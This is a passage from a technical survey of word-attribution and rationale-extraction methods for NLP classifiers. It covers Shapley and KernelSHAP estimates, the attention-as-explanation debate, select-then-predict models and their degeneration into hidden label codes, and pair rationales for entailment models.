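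The evenly weighted linear fit gave the same scores as the Shapley values in the toy example because only two of the words interact. If a classifier's score is 1 when three words are all present and 0 otherwise, each word has a Shapley value of 1/3, but the linear fit gives each word 1/4. The fit averages a word's contribution equally over all subsets of the other words. Sarpong and Commey identify this average as the Banzhaf value, another quantity from game theory.

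Exact Shapley values require the classifier's output for all 2ⁿ subsets of a sentence's n words, or about 34 million runs for a 25-word sentence. Shapley value sampling draws M random word orders and averages over them, which takes M(n − 1) + 2 runs, or 2,402 for the same sentence with 100 orders.

The scores depend on which orders are drawn. A single order gives the toy words either (0.8, 0.2, 0.1) or (0.4, 0.6, 0.1), so "boring" scores higher than "dreadful" half the time. With ten orders, this happens about 5% of the time. The variance is inversely proportional to M, the number of orders, so halving the typical error requires four times as many orders.

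### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values with a linear fit like LIME's. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's usual weights don't produce Shapley values, and derive weights that do. A subset that keeps k of the n words gets the weight

π = (n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of subsets of that size. The fit must also match the classifier exactly on the blank input and on the full text. If it covers all subsets, its coefficients equal the Shapley values.

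Software instead fits the linear model to a random sample of subsets, usually drawn with probabilities proportional to these weights. Very small and very large subsets are therefore the most likely. For a 25-word text, 28% of the draws keep exactly one word or remove exactly one. The user sets the number of classifier runs, and Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP needs fewer runs than Shapley value sampling to reach similar accuracy.

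The sampled subsets differ from one run to the next. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, repeated the procedure 250 times for one prediction from census data and found that almost all of the error came from this random variation and very little from systematic bias. They recommend pairing every sampled subset with its complement, which made the estimates converge faster. For example, a subset that keeps only "dreadful" is paired with one that keeps "boring" and "plot". They also show how to estimate the remaining uncertainty during sampling and stop when it is small enough, which is safer than fixing the number of samples in advance.

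To avoid the repeated runs, Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva (2025), in *PLEX*, trained a small network to predict LIME or SHAP scores from BERT's token vectors. It agreed with the original methods about 92% of the time and cut the computation by four orders of magnitude. But such a network also learns the errors of LIME or SHAP, and it needs new training data for each classifier.

### Whether attention weights explain a prediction

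Attention weights are a convenient candidate for an explanation because they are positive, add up to one, and require no computation beyond the original run. Jain and Wallace (2019) challenged their use as explanations in *Attention is not Explanation*. They mainly studied LSTM classifiers with one attention layer, which takes a weighted average of all the token vectors just before the output.

Their first experiment compared attention weights with gradients and with leave-one-out (occlusion) scores. Attention agreed only weakly with either, while the other two agreed well with each other. In the second experiment, they shuffled the attention weights of trained models, then searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged, and often found them. They argued that if very different weights lead to the same output, the original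 weights can't be the reason for it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first result but rejected the conclusion from the second. A model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network, but Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce the replacements. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be one valid explanation without being the only one.

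They then ran four tests of their own:

- **Uniform weights.** They trained models that gave every token the same weight. On a news dataset, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention could explain little there. On hospital notes about diabetes it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- **Random seeds.** They trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies anyway. It was stable on short film-review sentences. On one class of the diabetes notes it varied widely, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternative weights look less remarkable.
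- **A simpler model.** They fed the LSTM's attention weights to a network that processes each token without its context. On the diabetes notes this network scored 0.753, compared with 0.699 when it learned its own weights and 0.404 with uniform weights.
- **A trained adversary.** They trained a whole model to make the same predictions with different attention. This worked, but the weights differed less than those Jain and Wallace had found text by text. In the simpler model, the adversary's weights scored only 0.503 on the diabetes notes, though on notes about anaemia they did as well as the originals.

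The replies weaken the argument from alternative weights, but they don't show that attention is faithful. The simpler-model test shows that attention tends to pick out words that are informative for the task. A word can be informative without having influenced this classifier's decision, so the test provides little evidence about faithfulness. The replies also don't refute the finding that attention agrees only weakly with gradients and occlusion.

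According to *Order in the Court* (2021), Bastings and Filippova (2020) asked why researchers worry about the faithfulness of attention when saliency methods already exist. This is a strong practical argument. An attention weight describes one step inside the network, and the vectors it applies to already mix information from several words. A gradient or an occlusion score covers the whole computation from input to output. Attention therefore has to outperform saliency methods to be worth using, although the argument doesn't prove that those methods are faithful.

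*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that the studies by Jain and Wallace and by Wiegreffe and Pinter both relied mainly on experiments. It cites later work that found that whether attention weights explain a model's predictions depends heavily on the task. The LSTMs in the two earlier studies had a single set of attention weights per text, but the base version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, so a user would have to choose among 144 sets or combine them.

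### Tracing contributions through the whole transformer

Attention rollout combines the layers by multiplication. It averages the heads in each layer to get a matrix A, whose rows show how much each token attends to every other. A transformer layer also carries each token's own vector forward unchanged, through what is called a residual connection. Rollout represents this by averaging A with the identity matrix I:

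rollout = product over layers of (A + I) / 2

Suppose the special token that BERT uses for classification attends 0.6 to "dreadful" and 0.4 to itself, and "dreadful" attends only to itself. Averaging the attention matrix with the identity matrix changes the classification token's weights to 0.3 and 0.7. Over two such layers, the share of "dreadful" in the classification token is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.51.

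Rollout still uses only attention weights, and a token with a high weight can contribute little if the vector it passes on is short. *Order in the Court* credits Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) with addressing this problem. Rollout also leaves out the feed-forward parts of each layer and the final classification step. It therefore gives the same scores for every class and can't separate evidence for a class from evidence against it.

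Value zeroing measures influence more directly. In each layer, every token has a "value vector", which the other tokens receive in proportion to their attention weights. The method sets one token's value vector to zero, keeps the attention weights fixed, and measures how much the layer's output vectors change. Repeating this for every token gives a matrix of influences for that layer, and multiplying the matrices can again combine the layers. The resulting scores reflect the content that tokens exchange, but they are still not specific to a class.

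DecompX goes further and uses all the components and layers of the transformer, as Edin and colleagues note. It writes each token's vector as a sum of parts, one for each input token, and carries the parts separately through every layer to the class logits, which gives each word a signed contribution to each class. The split is exact for additions and matrix multiplications, but the method has to replace non-linear functions with linear approximations. It also treats the attention weights as fixed, so it misses the influence a word has by changing how much other words attend to each other.

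DecompX needs only one pass through the network but uses a lot of memory. For a 512-token text, each layer has 512 × 512 parts of 768 numbers each, or about 200 million numbers.

### Access, cost and unnatural inputs

| Method | Access needed | Runs for n tokens | Inputs the classifier must handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | outputs | n + 1 | one word missing |
| LIME | outputs | 5,000 by default | about half the words missing on average |
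| Shapley value sampling | outputs | about n per random order | everything from blank to full text |
| KernelSHAP | outputs | set by the user, often thousands | many nearly blank or nearly full texts |
| Attention, rollout | attention weights | 1 | the original text |
| Value zeroing | all internal numbers | equivalent to about n + 1 | original text, altered inside the network |
| DecompX | all internal numbers | 1, with high memory use | the original text |

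Scoring words without gradients takes a lot of computation on long texts. For BERT on film reviews, Atanasova and colleagues measured about 120 times as much computation for occlusion as for a plain gradient, 750 times for LIME and 4,500 times for Shapley value sampling. On the much shorter e-SNLI pairs, Shapley value sampling took 330 times as much as a plain gradient.

Some interfaces return only a label, without a probability. Occlusion is then almost useless, because removing one word seldom changes the label. Suppose the toy detector returns only whether the score exceeds 0.5. Removing any single word leaves its answer unchanged, so all three occlusion scores are zero. An evenly weighted linear fit over the eight subsets still gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which identify the two words that matter but no longer show which is stronger.

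Methods that remove many words depend on how the classifier behaves on fragments that no one would write. Its outputs on these fragments can be misleading, as when Feng and colleagues' one-word hypotheses kept their labels with high confidence. Training with random masks, as described earlier, makes the fragments more like the classifier's training data. Another remedy is to fill each gap with likely words from a language model and average the classifier's outputs.

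Filling the gaps with a language model keeps the text natural but changes what the scores mean. Suppose a review contains "utterly dreadful" and the classifier ignores "utterly". When only "dreadful" is removed, the language model will often replace it with another harsh word, which raises the score for a negative review. "Utterly" then gets credit for a prediction it did not influence. Sarpong and Commey describe a long-running dispute over this choice, in which one side objects to unnatural inputs and the other to confusing correlation with influence. The second objection is more serious when the goal is to find out which words a classifier used, because a method that credits ignored words can't reliably expose a shortcut.

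## From word scores to a rationale, and classifiers that choose one first

Turning an attribution into a rationale takes a rule for which tokens to keep. Take the review "The acting is fine but the plot is utterly dreadful", and suppose a method produces these scores for the negative class:

| The | acting | is | fine | but | the | plot | is | utterly | dreadful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
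| 0 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The usual rules give different rationales:

- Keeping the three highest scores, or the top 30%, gives "plot", "utterly" and "dreadful".
- Keeping the three neighbouring words with the highest total gives "is utterly dreadful".
- Keeping every word that scores above 0.5 gives "dreadful" alone.

Keeping every word that scores above a threshold lets the rationale's length vary with the text, but the threshold has to be set separately for each scoring method because the methods use different scales. Keeping a fixed percentage of the words works with any scale, but it selects the same share of words whether a text has one informative word or twenty.

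The scores of word pieces also have to be combined into word scores, since a rationale of half-words is hard to read. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) adds up the scores of a word's pieces. This keeps the total unchanged, which suits methods whose scores satisfy completeness, but it favours words with many pieces. A word with three pieces scoring 0.1 each ranks above a single-piece word scoring 0.25, though it would rank below it if the piece scores were averaged or only the highest were used.

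Jain and colleagues set each rationale's length to the average share of words that people had marked in that dataset, rounded to the nearest ten percent. That share depends heavily on the annotators' instructions. In one set of film reviews, annotators marked 9% of the words in the training texts and 31% in the test texts, for which DeYoung and colleagues had collected more complete annotations.

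Jain and colleagues also tried sharing one total word limit across a whole dataset, so that texts with many high scores get longer rationales. They conclude that this made no significant difference to classifiers trained on the rationales. Their t-tests support this for separate words but not for unbroken spans, where the shared limit significantly lowered F1 on three of five datasets, by up to 4 points.

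People find spans easier to read. When crowd workers guessed the label of a film review from a rationale alone, they were right 92% of the time with spans and 87% with separate words. They were still right 84% of the time with randomly chosen spans of the same length, so a correct guess is weak evidence that a method chose the words well.

### Choosing the cut separately for each text

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, make these choices by search. For each text, they compute scores with six methods, including integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME and attention. From each set of scores, they extract candidate rationales of every length up to a maximum, both as the highest-scoring separate words and as the highest-scoring span. They then mask each candidate, run the classifier again, and keep the candidate that changes the output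 probabilities most. Testing lengths in steps of 2% of the text made the search about seven times faster on long texts. With a maximum length of 20%, it still takes roughly 120 extra runs per text, in addition to the computation for the six scoring methods.

The table compares this search with the best fixed settings on film-review sentences (SST), questions about a passage (MultiRC), news topics (AG News) and abstracts of clinical trials (Evidence Inference). Both measures are fractions of the drop in probability caused by blanking the whole text. Chrysostomou and Aletras report sufficiency on a scale where higher is better, so the table shows 1 minus their figures, which makes lower values better.

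| | SST | MultiRC | AG News | Evidence Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, best fixed settings | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| Comprehensiveness, chosen per text | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Sufficiency, best fixed settings | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Sufficiency, chosen per text | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.51 |

The search improves comprehensiveness largely because it keeps whichever words change the output most when they are missing, which is almost what comprehensiveness measures. Sufficiency is a more independent test, and the search scored worse on it on all four datasets, partly because it chose shorter rationales (16% of the text instead of 20% on SST, for example). The comparison also slightly disadvantages the search, because no single fixed setting achieves both of the best fixed scores. On Evidence Inference, spans gave the best sufficiency and separate words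 gave the best comprehensiveness.

Choosing only the rationale length for each text helped most on the long Evidence Inference abstracts, where it made spans up to 1.5 times as comprehensive. On the short SST sentences it brought no clear gain and often a loss. A fixed percentage can still be too tight for a very short text. For the sentence "It's just incredibly dull", the search returned only "incredibly" with a 20% limit, but "incredibly dull" with a 40% limit.

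### Selecting words before predicting

These rules all explain a classifier that has read the whole text. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) instead made the choice of words part of the classifier. A first network, the selector, reads the text and gives each word a probability of being kept. The program then randomly keeps or drops each word according to its probability, and a second network, the predictor, receives only the kept words.

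The training data contain no human rationales. The two networks learn together from the correct answers, which in the main experiment were beer ratings scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They minimise

cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × (words kept) + λ₂ × (switches between kept and dropped words)

The second term penalises long rationales and the third penalises scattered ones. In the film review above, the rationale "plot", "utterly", "dreadful" has three words and three switches, because the selection starts at "plot", stops after it, and starts again at "utterly". The span "is utterly dreadful" has three words and one switch. Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁, so the penalty is 9λ₁ for the scattered rationale and 5λ₁ for the span. The scattered rationale has the lower total only if it reduces the prediction error by more than 4λ₁.

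Training is difficult because a word is either in or out. A tiny change in the selector's parameters changes the probabilities but usually not the words drawn, so the ordinary chain rule gives the selector no signal. The average cost over all possible selections does change smoothly, but a beer review of 145 words, the average length, has more than 10⁴³ selections. Lei and colleagues therefore draw a few selections and estimate the gradient as

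average over the samples of [cost × ∂ log p(selection) / ∂θ]

where θ stands for the selector's parameters. Moving against this gradient makes cheap selections more likely relative to expensive ones. The estimate is right on average but noisy, because one cost covers the whole selection. If a selection of 15 words predicts well, all 15 become more likely, even if only two of them helped.

Annotators had labelled each sentence in about 1,000 test reviews with the aspect of the beer it describes. For appearance, 96% of the selected words came from the right sentences, compared with 81% for an attention model and 38% for a linear classifier. The figures for smell and palate were 95% and 80%. This measure checks whether the words are about the right topic, so "the" counts as correct if it is in the right sentence. The result also depended on training with a subset of the data in which Lei and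 colleagues had weakened the strong correlation between ratings of different aspects. Otherwise, the model could confuse one aspect with another.

Jain and colleagues later found the training unstable. When they retrained the model with BERT from five random starting points, its F1 score on SST ranged from 0.49 to 0.83. In many runs with other penalty weights, the selector kept either the whole text or none of it.

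Many newer models, including the one in *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026), avoid the noisy estimate by using straight-through Gumbel-softmax. The program adds random noise to the selector's scores and rounds the results to 0 or 1 for the predictor, but computes the gradient as if it had not rounded. Each word then gets its own training signal, though an approximate one. The length penalty in this version is the squared distance from a target. For a 200-word text with a target of 10%, keeping 25 words instead of 20 gives a penalty of 5² = 25.

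### Training the two parts separately

Jain and colleagues removed the joint training altogether. Their method, FRESH, has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on full texts and use it only to score words, for instance by gradients or attention.
2. Cut a rationale from each text's scores with a fixed rule.
3. Train a new classifier on the rationales alone, and use only this one for predictions.

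The word scores in the first step don't need to be faithful. Even if attention misrepresents the first classifier, the second one bases its prediction on the words it receives, and those words are the explanation. The next table gives F1 scores for the older model with its better cutting rule and for FRESH with its best combination of word scores and cutting rule.

| Dataset | Share of text kept | Full text | FRESH | Lei and colleagues' model |
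|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| AG News | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Evidence Inference | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| MultiRC | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

FRESH lost little on long texts, which often repeat their evidence. It lost most on SST, where 20% of an average sentence is about three words. Its scores on SST varied much less across random starting points than the older model's, and the attention-based version stayed between 0.80 and 0.82.

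### What "faithful by construction" guarantees

The predictor, however complex, never receives the discarded words, a guarantee that no post hoc method offers. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the rationale doesn't show why the selector chose these words or how the predictor used them. If the predictor receives "is utterly dreadful", it may have relied on "dreadful" alone.

The guarantee also covers only the classifier that reads the selected words. The selector reads the whole text, so changing a discarded word can change the selection and therefore the prediction. In the extreme case, the selector predicts the label itself and encodes it in its choice of words.

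*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple code of this kind. The selector keeps only the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. From the review above, it would keep only "The". The predictor learns that an opening word means "negative" and is right every time. The rationale is short and sufficient, and no discarded word reaches the predictor, but "The" doesn't explain why the review is negative. This failure is called degeneration.

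*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that such a code can work by selecting a single feature, provided the text fully determines the label and there are no more classes than features. For example, the position of one selected word in a 25-word sentence could distinguish 25 classes. The paper also describes a second failure, in which the selector omits words that determine which other words matter. A selector could treat "but" as a sign to ignore the first half of a review and pass on only words from the second half, leaving "but" out of the rationale even though it affected the decision.

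Degeneration also happens in practice. The selector in *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) degenerated in most cases, usually by choosing the first sentence for one class and any other sentence for the other. The remedy was to discard every saved version of the model in which the positions of the chosen words differed too much between the classes. This check is easy for anyone training such a model to run, but it catches only selectors that encode the class by position.

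FRESH does not reward the selector for helping the second classifier, so training does not encourage a code between them. A code could still arise by accident, because the first classifier uses the whole text. If its scores tend to peak on different kinds of filler word for different labels, the second classifier can learn to predict the label from that pattern.

### Looking for a hidden code

If a rationale carries only a code for the label, the real evidence must still be in the discarded words. To test for this, Yu and colleagues trained a separate predictor on the words discarded from short beer reviews. A classifier given the full reviews was 87.1% accurate. One selector received a predicted label as an extra input, which makes encoding easy, and its rationales gave 87.0% accuracy. It had apparently left most of the evidence out of them, because the words it discarded gave 85.8%, more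 than the 83.1% from the words left after a random selection.

Their remedy includes the second predictor in training and penalises the selector when the leftovers reveal the label. Accuracy on the leftovers fell to 73.6%, while accuracy on the rationales fell only to 85.3%. High accuracy on the leftovers doesn't prove that the selector uses a code, because if a review states its verdict several times, the leftovers will reveal the label even when the selector uses no code. A comparison with a random selection of the same size is more informative.

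Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, argue that training the selector and predictor jointly can create shortcuts even when the dataset has none. In one positive beer review, the rationale was a single full stop. A full stop carries no information about the beer, but if the selector happens to pick it slightly more often from positive reviews, the predictor learns to associate it with a positive label. Choosing it again then improves the results, so training reinforces the choice.

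To show how readily a predictor learns from uninformative text, Liu and colleagues trained a selector without any reward for accuracy, so that it picked an arbitrary 10% of each review. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. A predictor trained on full texts was only about 58% accurate on the same fragments, so they contained little evidence. But the first predictor did poorly on new reviews, which suggests that it had mostly memorised its training data. The experiment shows that training can reinforce a bad selector, but not that selectors usually turn bad.

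Their second test is closer to practice. They trained a third network, the attacker, to pick words from a review that make the predictor output the wrong label. If the predictor has learned to treat a full stop as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can pick a full stop from a negative review and get a positive label. Liu and colleagues report a very high success rate against the ordinary model, though some of these successes may be legitimate, because a negative review can contain real praise. They then trained the predictor to assign equal probability to both labels when given the attacker's picks, and the success rate fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

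With this repair, the rationales agreed better with human marks in all nine beer settings, by 0.9 to 9 F1 points. But each text experiment used only one random starting point, so the evidence is weak, because results from this type of model vary so much between runs.

Larger language models seem to make the problem worse. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) notes that most earlier fixes used small recurrent networks, and that the same designs choose poor rationales when built on pre-trained models. Liu and colleagues' results fit this. Their best model for beer appearance, with rationales of about 10% of the text, scored 57.7 against human annotations with a recurrent network and 33.6 with BERT. Automatic detection can also fail. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) found that simple codes could pass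 EVAL-X, a measure meant to detect them.

### Training a classifier to depend on its rationale

Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *UNIREX*, avoid both the hidden code and the loss of accuracy by letting the classifier read the whole text. A second network scores the words, and the highest-scoring percentage becomes the rationale. Training minimises a combined loss:

loss = prediction error + α₁ × comprehensiveness loss + α₂ × sufficiency loss + α₃ × plausibility loss

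The comprehensiveness loss is low when the classifier does much worse without the rationale, and the sufficiency loss is low when it does well with the rationale alone. A margin limits both, because otherwise the classifier could keep lowering the comprehensiveness loss by doing ever worse on texts without their rationales. The plausibility loss is low when the rationale agrees with human marks.

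Selecting a fixed percentage of the top-scoring words gives no useful gradient, so the first two losses can't adjust the word scores directly. Instead, they train the classifier to depend more on the words in the rationale. They affect the scores only if the classifier shares layers with the network that produces them. Because this training changes the classifier, UNIREX is unsuitable for explaining one already in use. The classifier can also still use words outside the rationale, so the design doesn't guarantee that the rationale includes every word that influenced the prediction.

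On five datasets, the best version of UNIREX beat the baselines by 32.9% on average on a combined measure that Chan and colleagues devised. For each metric, the worst method in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1. Faithfulness, plausibility and accuracy each count for a third of the combined score. If three methods had accuracies of 93%, 94% and 95%, they would get 0, 0.5 and 1, so a trivial difference in accuracy can count as much as a large one in faithfulness. Adding or removing a weak method can also change the other methods' scores.

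On the separate scores, the UNIREX versions trained on all three goals were at or near the top for plausibility and accuracy, but only moderate for faithfulness. Versions of FRESH and a similar model that were also trained on human marks scored higher on faithfulness and lower on accuracy. The 32.9% is therefore not a reason to prefer UNIREX for someone who needs a faithful rationale. UNIREX's lead over the strongest rival also shrank to 9.2% without human marks.

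### Optimising a mask for a single text

Optimising a mask applies the goals of select-then-predict models to a classifier that already exists. Brinner and Zarrieß (2023), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, call their version MaRC. It trains no selector. For each text, it gives every word i a mask value λᵢ between 0 and 1 and blends the word's embedding xᵢ with that of the padding token, b:

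x̃ᵢ = λᵢxᵢ + (1 − λᵢ)b

It also builds the complement, in which λᵢ and 1 − λᵢ swap places. Gradient descent then adjusts the mask until the blended text scores high for the class and the complement scores low, with a penalty on the total amount kept. Each word's mask value also influences its neighbours, over a distance that the optimisation can adjust, so the kept words tend to form phrases. All the pieces of a word share one mask value.

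No selector is trained across many texts, and the classifier is never trained on the rationales, so a code can't develop between the two. But optimisation can still find blends of words and padding that score high for no sensible reason, because these blends are unlike the inputs the classifier was trained on. Brinner and Zarrieß counter this by adding noise and by randomly setting some mask values to 0 or 1 at each step.

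They tested MaRC on film reviews with BERT. The table shows agreement with human marks (token F1) and the two removal measures, which they averaged over rationales covering 5% to 95% of the text.

| Method | Token F1 | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.473 | 0.028 | 0.518 |
| Occlusion | 0.432 | 0.022 | 0.415 |
| Integrated gradients (better version) | 0.431 | 0.048 | 0.528 |
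| LIME | 0.436 | 0.047 | 0.496 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.428 | −0.015 | 0.728 |

MaRC's rationales agreed best with the human annotations, but Shapley value sampling did clearly better on both removal measures. The complement term matters a great deal, since MaRC's comprehensiveness fell to 0.304 without it. These results come from a single text dataset, which Brinner and Zarrieß chose because its annotations cover whole phrases. That suits MaRC, which favours phrases. MaRC needs hundreds of forward and backward passes for each rationale, which takes two to three minutes for a long text.

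*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) applied MaRC and the per-text search of Chrysostomou and Aletras to judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. It changed MaRC to look for evidence for the predicted label rather than the correct label, which Brinner and Zarrieß had used. The correct label is unknown when a classifier is in use, and it is the wrong label to explain when the classifier makes a mistake. The legal experts' disagreement with the resulting rationales counts against their plausibility, but the cause could be a flaw in the methods or a classifier that decides cases on grounds no lawyer would accept.

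## Entailment models: explaining a judgement about two texts

An entailment model judges how two texts relate, but a list of highlighted words doesn't show how words in one text relate to words in the other. In the stick example, "holds a stick" contradicts "empty-handed". A rationale that lists "adult", "holds", "stick", "away" and "empty-handed" leaves readers to guess which of these words the classifier connected.

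Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared three forms of rationale for such tasks:

- single tokens, such as "stick" and "empty"
- token pairs with one token from each text, such as "stick" and "empty"
- span pairs with one unbroken phrase from each text, such as "holds a stick" and "empty-handed"

### Scoring pairs

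Sun and colleagues extended three single-token methods to pairs of tokens. The attention score of a pair is the average attention weight between its two tokens, taken from the most important head in the last layer. Layer-wise attention attribution, the version based on integrated gradients, computes attributions for attention weights instead of embeddings. It scores the links between tokens in every layer, combines the scores across layers, and averages those that connect the two tokens.

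Bivariate Shapley values measure what word i contributes when word j is already present:

φ(i | j) = sum over subsets S that contain j but not i of weight(S) × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

The formula uses the ordinary Shapley value's weights, so it covers only the half of the word orders in which j comes before i. The pair's score is the average of φ(i | j) and φ(j | i).

A positive pair score does not prove that the classifier combined the two words. Suppose a classifier gives contradiction a score of 1 when "stick" and "empty-handed" are both present and 0 otherwise. Each word then scores 0.5 given the other, so the pair scores 0.5. Now suppose the score depends only on the shortcut "away". "Away" scores 0.5 given any premise word, and the premise word scores 0 given "away", so each such pair scores 0.25 even though the classifier ignores the premise.

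To get span pairs, Sun and colleagues used a method that Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein (2023), in *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans*, had developed for attention weights. The method treats tokens as points in a network and links them only across the two texts, using the pair scores as link strengths. The Louvain algorithm then searches for groups of tokens with strong links to each other and weak links to the rest. Neighbouring tokens in a group form a span. The spans don't have to match grammatical phrases, so they can begin or end in the middle of one.

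### How the three forms compare

Sun and colleagues tested all three forms on SNLI and on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset in which Wikipedia evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is not enough to decide. They fine-tuned BERT and BART (an encoder-decoder transformer) and sampled 4,000 examples from each part of each dataset. Two datasets, two models and three scoring techniques give 12 comparisons.

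The top-ranked span pair contains more words than the top-ranked token, so removing the pair would usually change the prediction more. To make the comparison fair, Sun and colleagues counted the distinct tokens in the top span pairs for each example, then went down the other two rankings until they had the same number. They used three span pairs for the faithfulness tests and one for simulatability.

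They measured four properties:

- **Faithfulness.** They replaced the selected tokens with masks (comprehensiveness) or masked everything else (sufficiency), adding one item at a time. At each step they recorded whether the predicted label changed, not how far its probability fell.
- **Agreement with annotators.** They used average precision, which rewards a ranking for placing human-marked items near the top. If a person marked two words and a method ranks them first and fourth, precision is 1 at the first and 2/4 at the fourth, and the average is 0.75.
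- **Simulatability.** They trained a second model to predict the first model's labels from texts with the rationale marked. The score is its gain in F1 over a model trained on unmarked texts.
- **Complexity.** They divided each score's absolute value by the total to get shares p, and computed the entropy, −Σ p ln p. Four equal scores give 1.39, while shares of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 give 0.59. Lower values mean that a few items stand out.

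The table counts how often each form had the best result.

| Property | Tokens | Token pairs | Span pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Sufficiency | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Agreement on tokens | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Simulatability | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Complexity (one tie) | 4 | 1 | 6 |

Span pairs never had the best comprehensiveness, probably because a phrase includes words that the classifier doesn't need. Their lead in sufficiency is less certain, because Sun and colleagues' formula counts preserved predictions, so higher scores are better, but they label their charts "the lower the better". On FEVER, both kinds of pairs also had little or no advantage over randomly chosen ones.

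The agreement scores look high mainly because chance agreement is high. For BERT on SNLI, span pairs scored by attention reached 78.3% agreement, but random spans reached 77.0%. Across all 12 comparisons, single tokens beat their random baseline only twice, token pairs eight times and span pairs seven times.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the methods linked the same words or phrases as people did. Span pairs always scored higher than token pairs, with a best result of 57.4%, but random span pairs also scored higher than random token pairs. For BART on SNLI, token pairs scored 19 to 21 points above chance and span pairs only 6 to 19. Much of the apparent advantage of spans therefore comes from how the measure treats longer units.

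In the simulatability test, span pairs raised F1 by up to 7.9 points, from 79.9% to 87.8%, while single tokens raised it by 8.3 points in the same setting. For these results, Sun and colleagues marked the rationale inside the text with brackets and rank numbers. When they appended it to the end of the text instead, span pairs had the largest gain in eight comparisons, and in only two of the six with BERT.

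Highlights can leak the label, although Sun and colleagues argue that they can't because they add no information to the input. The highlights come from the model whose label the second model has to predict, so their positions can partly indicate that label, much as a selector's choice of words can encode one. A gain in F1 therefore doesn't show that the rationale would help a person understand the decision.

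Complexity is also an imperfect guide to readability. Token pairs had the highest entropy in nine of the 12 comparisons, which suggests that fewer of them have scores that clearly stand out. But the measure counts a span pair as one item however many words it contains.

None of these tests shows that a link between two phrases is faithful. The removal tests mask the tokens in a pair regardless of how the method paired them, so swapping the partners of two pairs could leave the result unchanged. Agreement on links measures only plausibility. Single tokens are the better-supported choice for finding out which words a classifier depended on. Pairs are a hypothesis about how the classifier combined those words, and a user can test it by changing each phrase separately and then both together.

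### When the classifier needs only one text

Cues in the hypothesis alone often reveal the label. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) trained ELECTRA-Small, a compact encoder, on SNLI. The model was 89.4% accurate with both texts and 61.6% accurate when trained on the hypothesis alone. In the training data, "nobody is" occurs in 1,784 hypotheses labelled as contradictions and in none with another label.

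The wording of a hypothesis can reveal the other labels too. Crowd workers often wrote entailed hypotheses by generalising, for instance from "dog" to "animal", and neutral ones by adding a purpose or intention. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that the instructions may have encouraged this, because they included the sample hypotheses "There are animals outdoors" and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."

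Hypothesis length is also a cue. About half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and a similar share of those with five or fewer are entailed. A rationale that only selects words cannot show that a classifier relied on length.

Gururangan and colleagues also split the test set by whether their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled each example correctly. The best of three ordinary entailment models scored 93.4% on the examples the classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. The gap suggests that the model relies on the same cues as the classifier, but some of those cues reflect real inferences, such as from "dog" to "animal". Ravuru and Srivastava's rewriting tests give stronger evidence that models rely on such cues, with BERT using nine of ten candidate cues and RoBERTa using six.

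*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found the same problem when language models wrote the hypotheses. Classifiers could still label the hypotheses without the premise. Those trained on one language model's data worked much better on other models' data than on SNLI, which suggests that hypotheses written by different models contain similar patterns.

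A correct label predicted from the hypothesis alone gives little information about the reason for it. Camburu and colleagues trained one network to predict labels and another to write explanations, both from hypotheses alone. On the same 100 examples, the first predicted 66 labels correctly, while the second wrote only about 7 correct explanations.

Shortcuts in the hypothesis are a particular problem for pair-based rationales. Every pair must include a premise word, so pairs can't show that the classifier ignored the premise, as the "away" calculation illustrates. Single-token scores can show this by giving the premise almost no weight. Before relying on pairs, a user should replace the premise with an uninformative sentence, as Ignatev and colleagues did, and check whether the prediction stays the same.

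### When the reason is something missing

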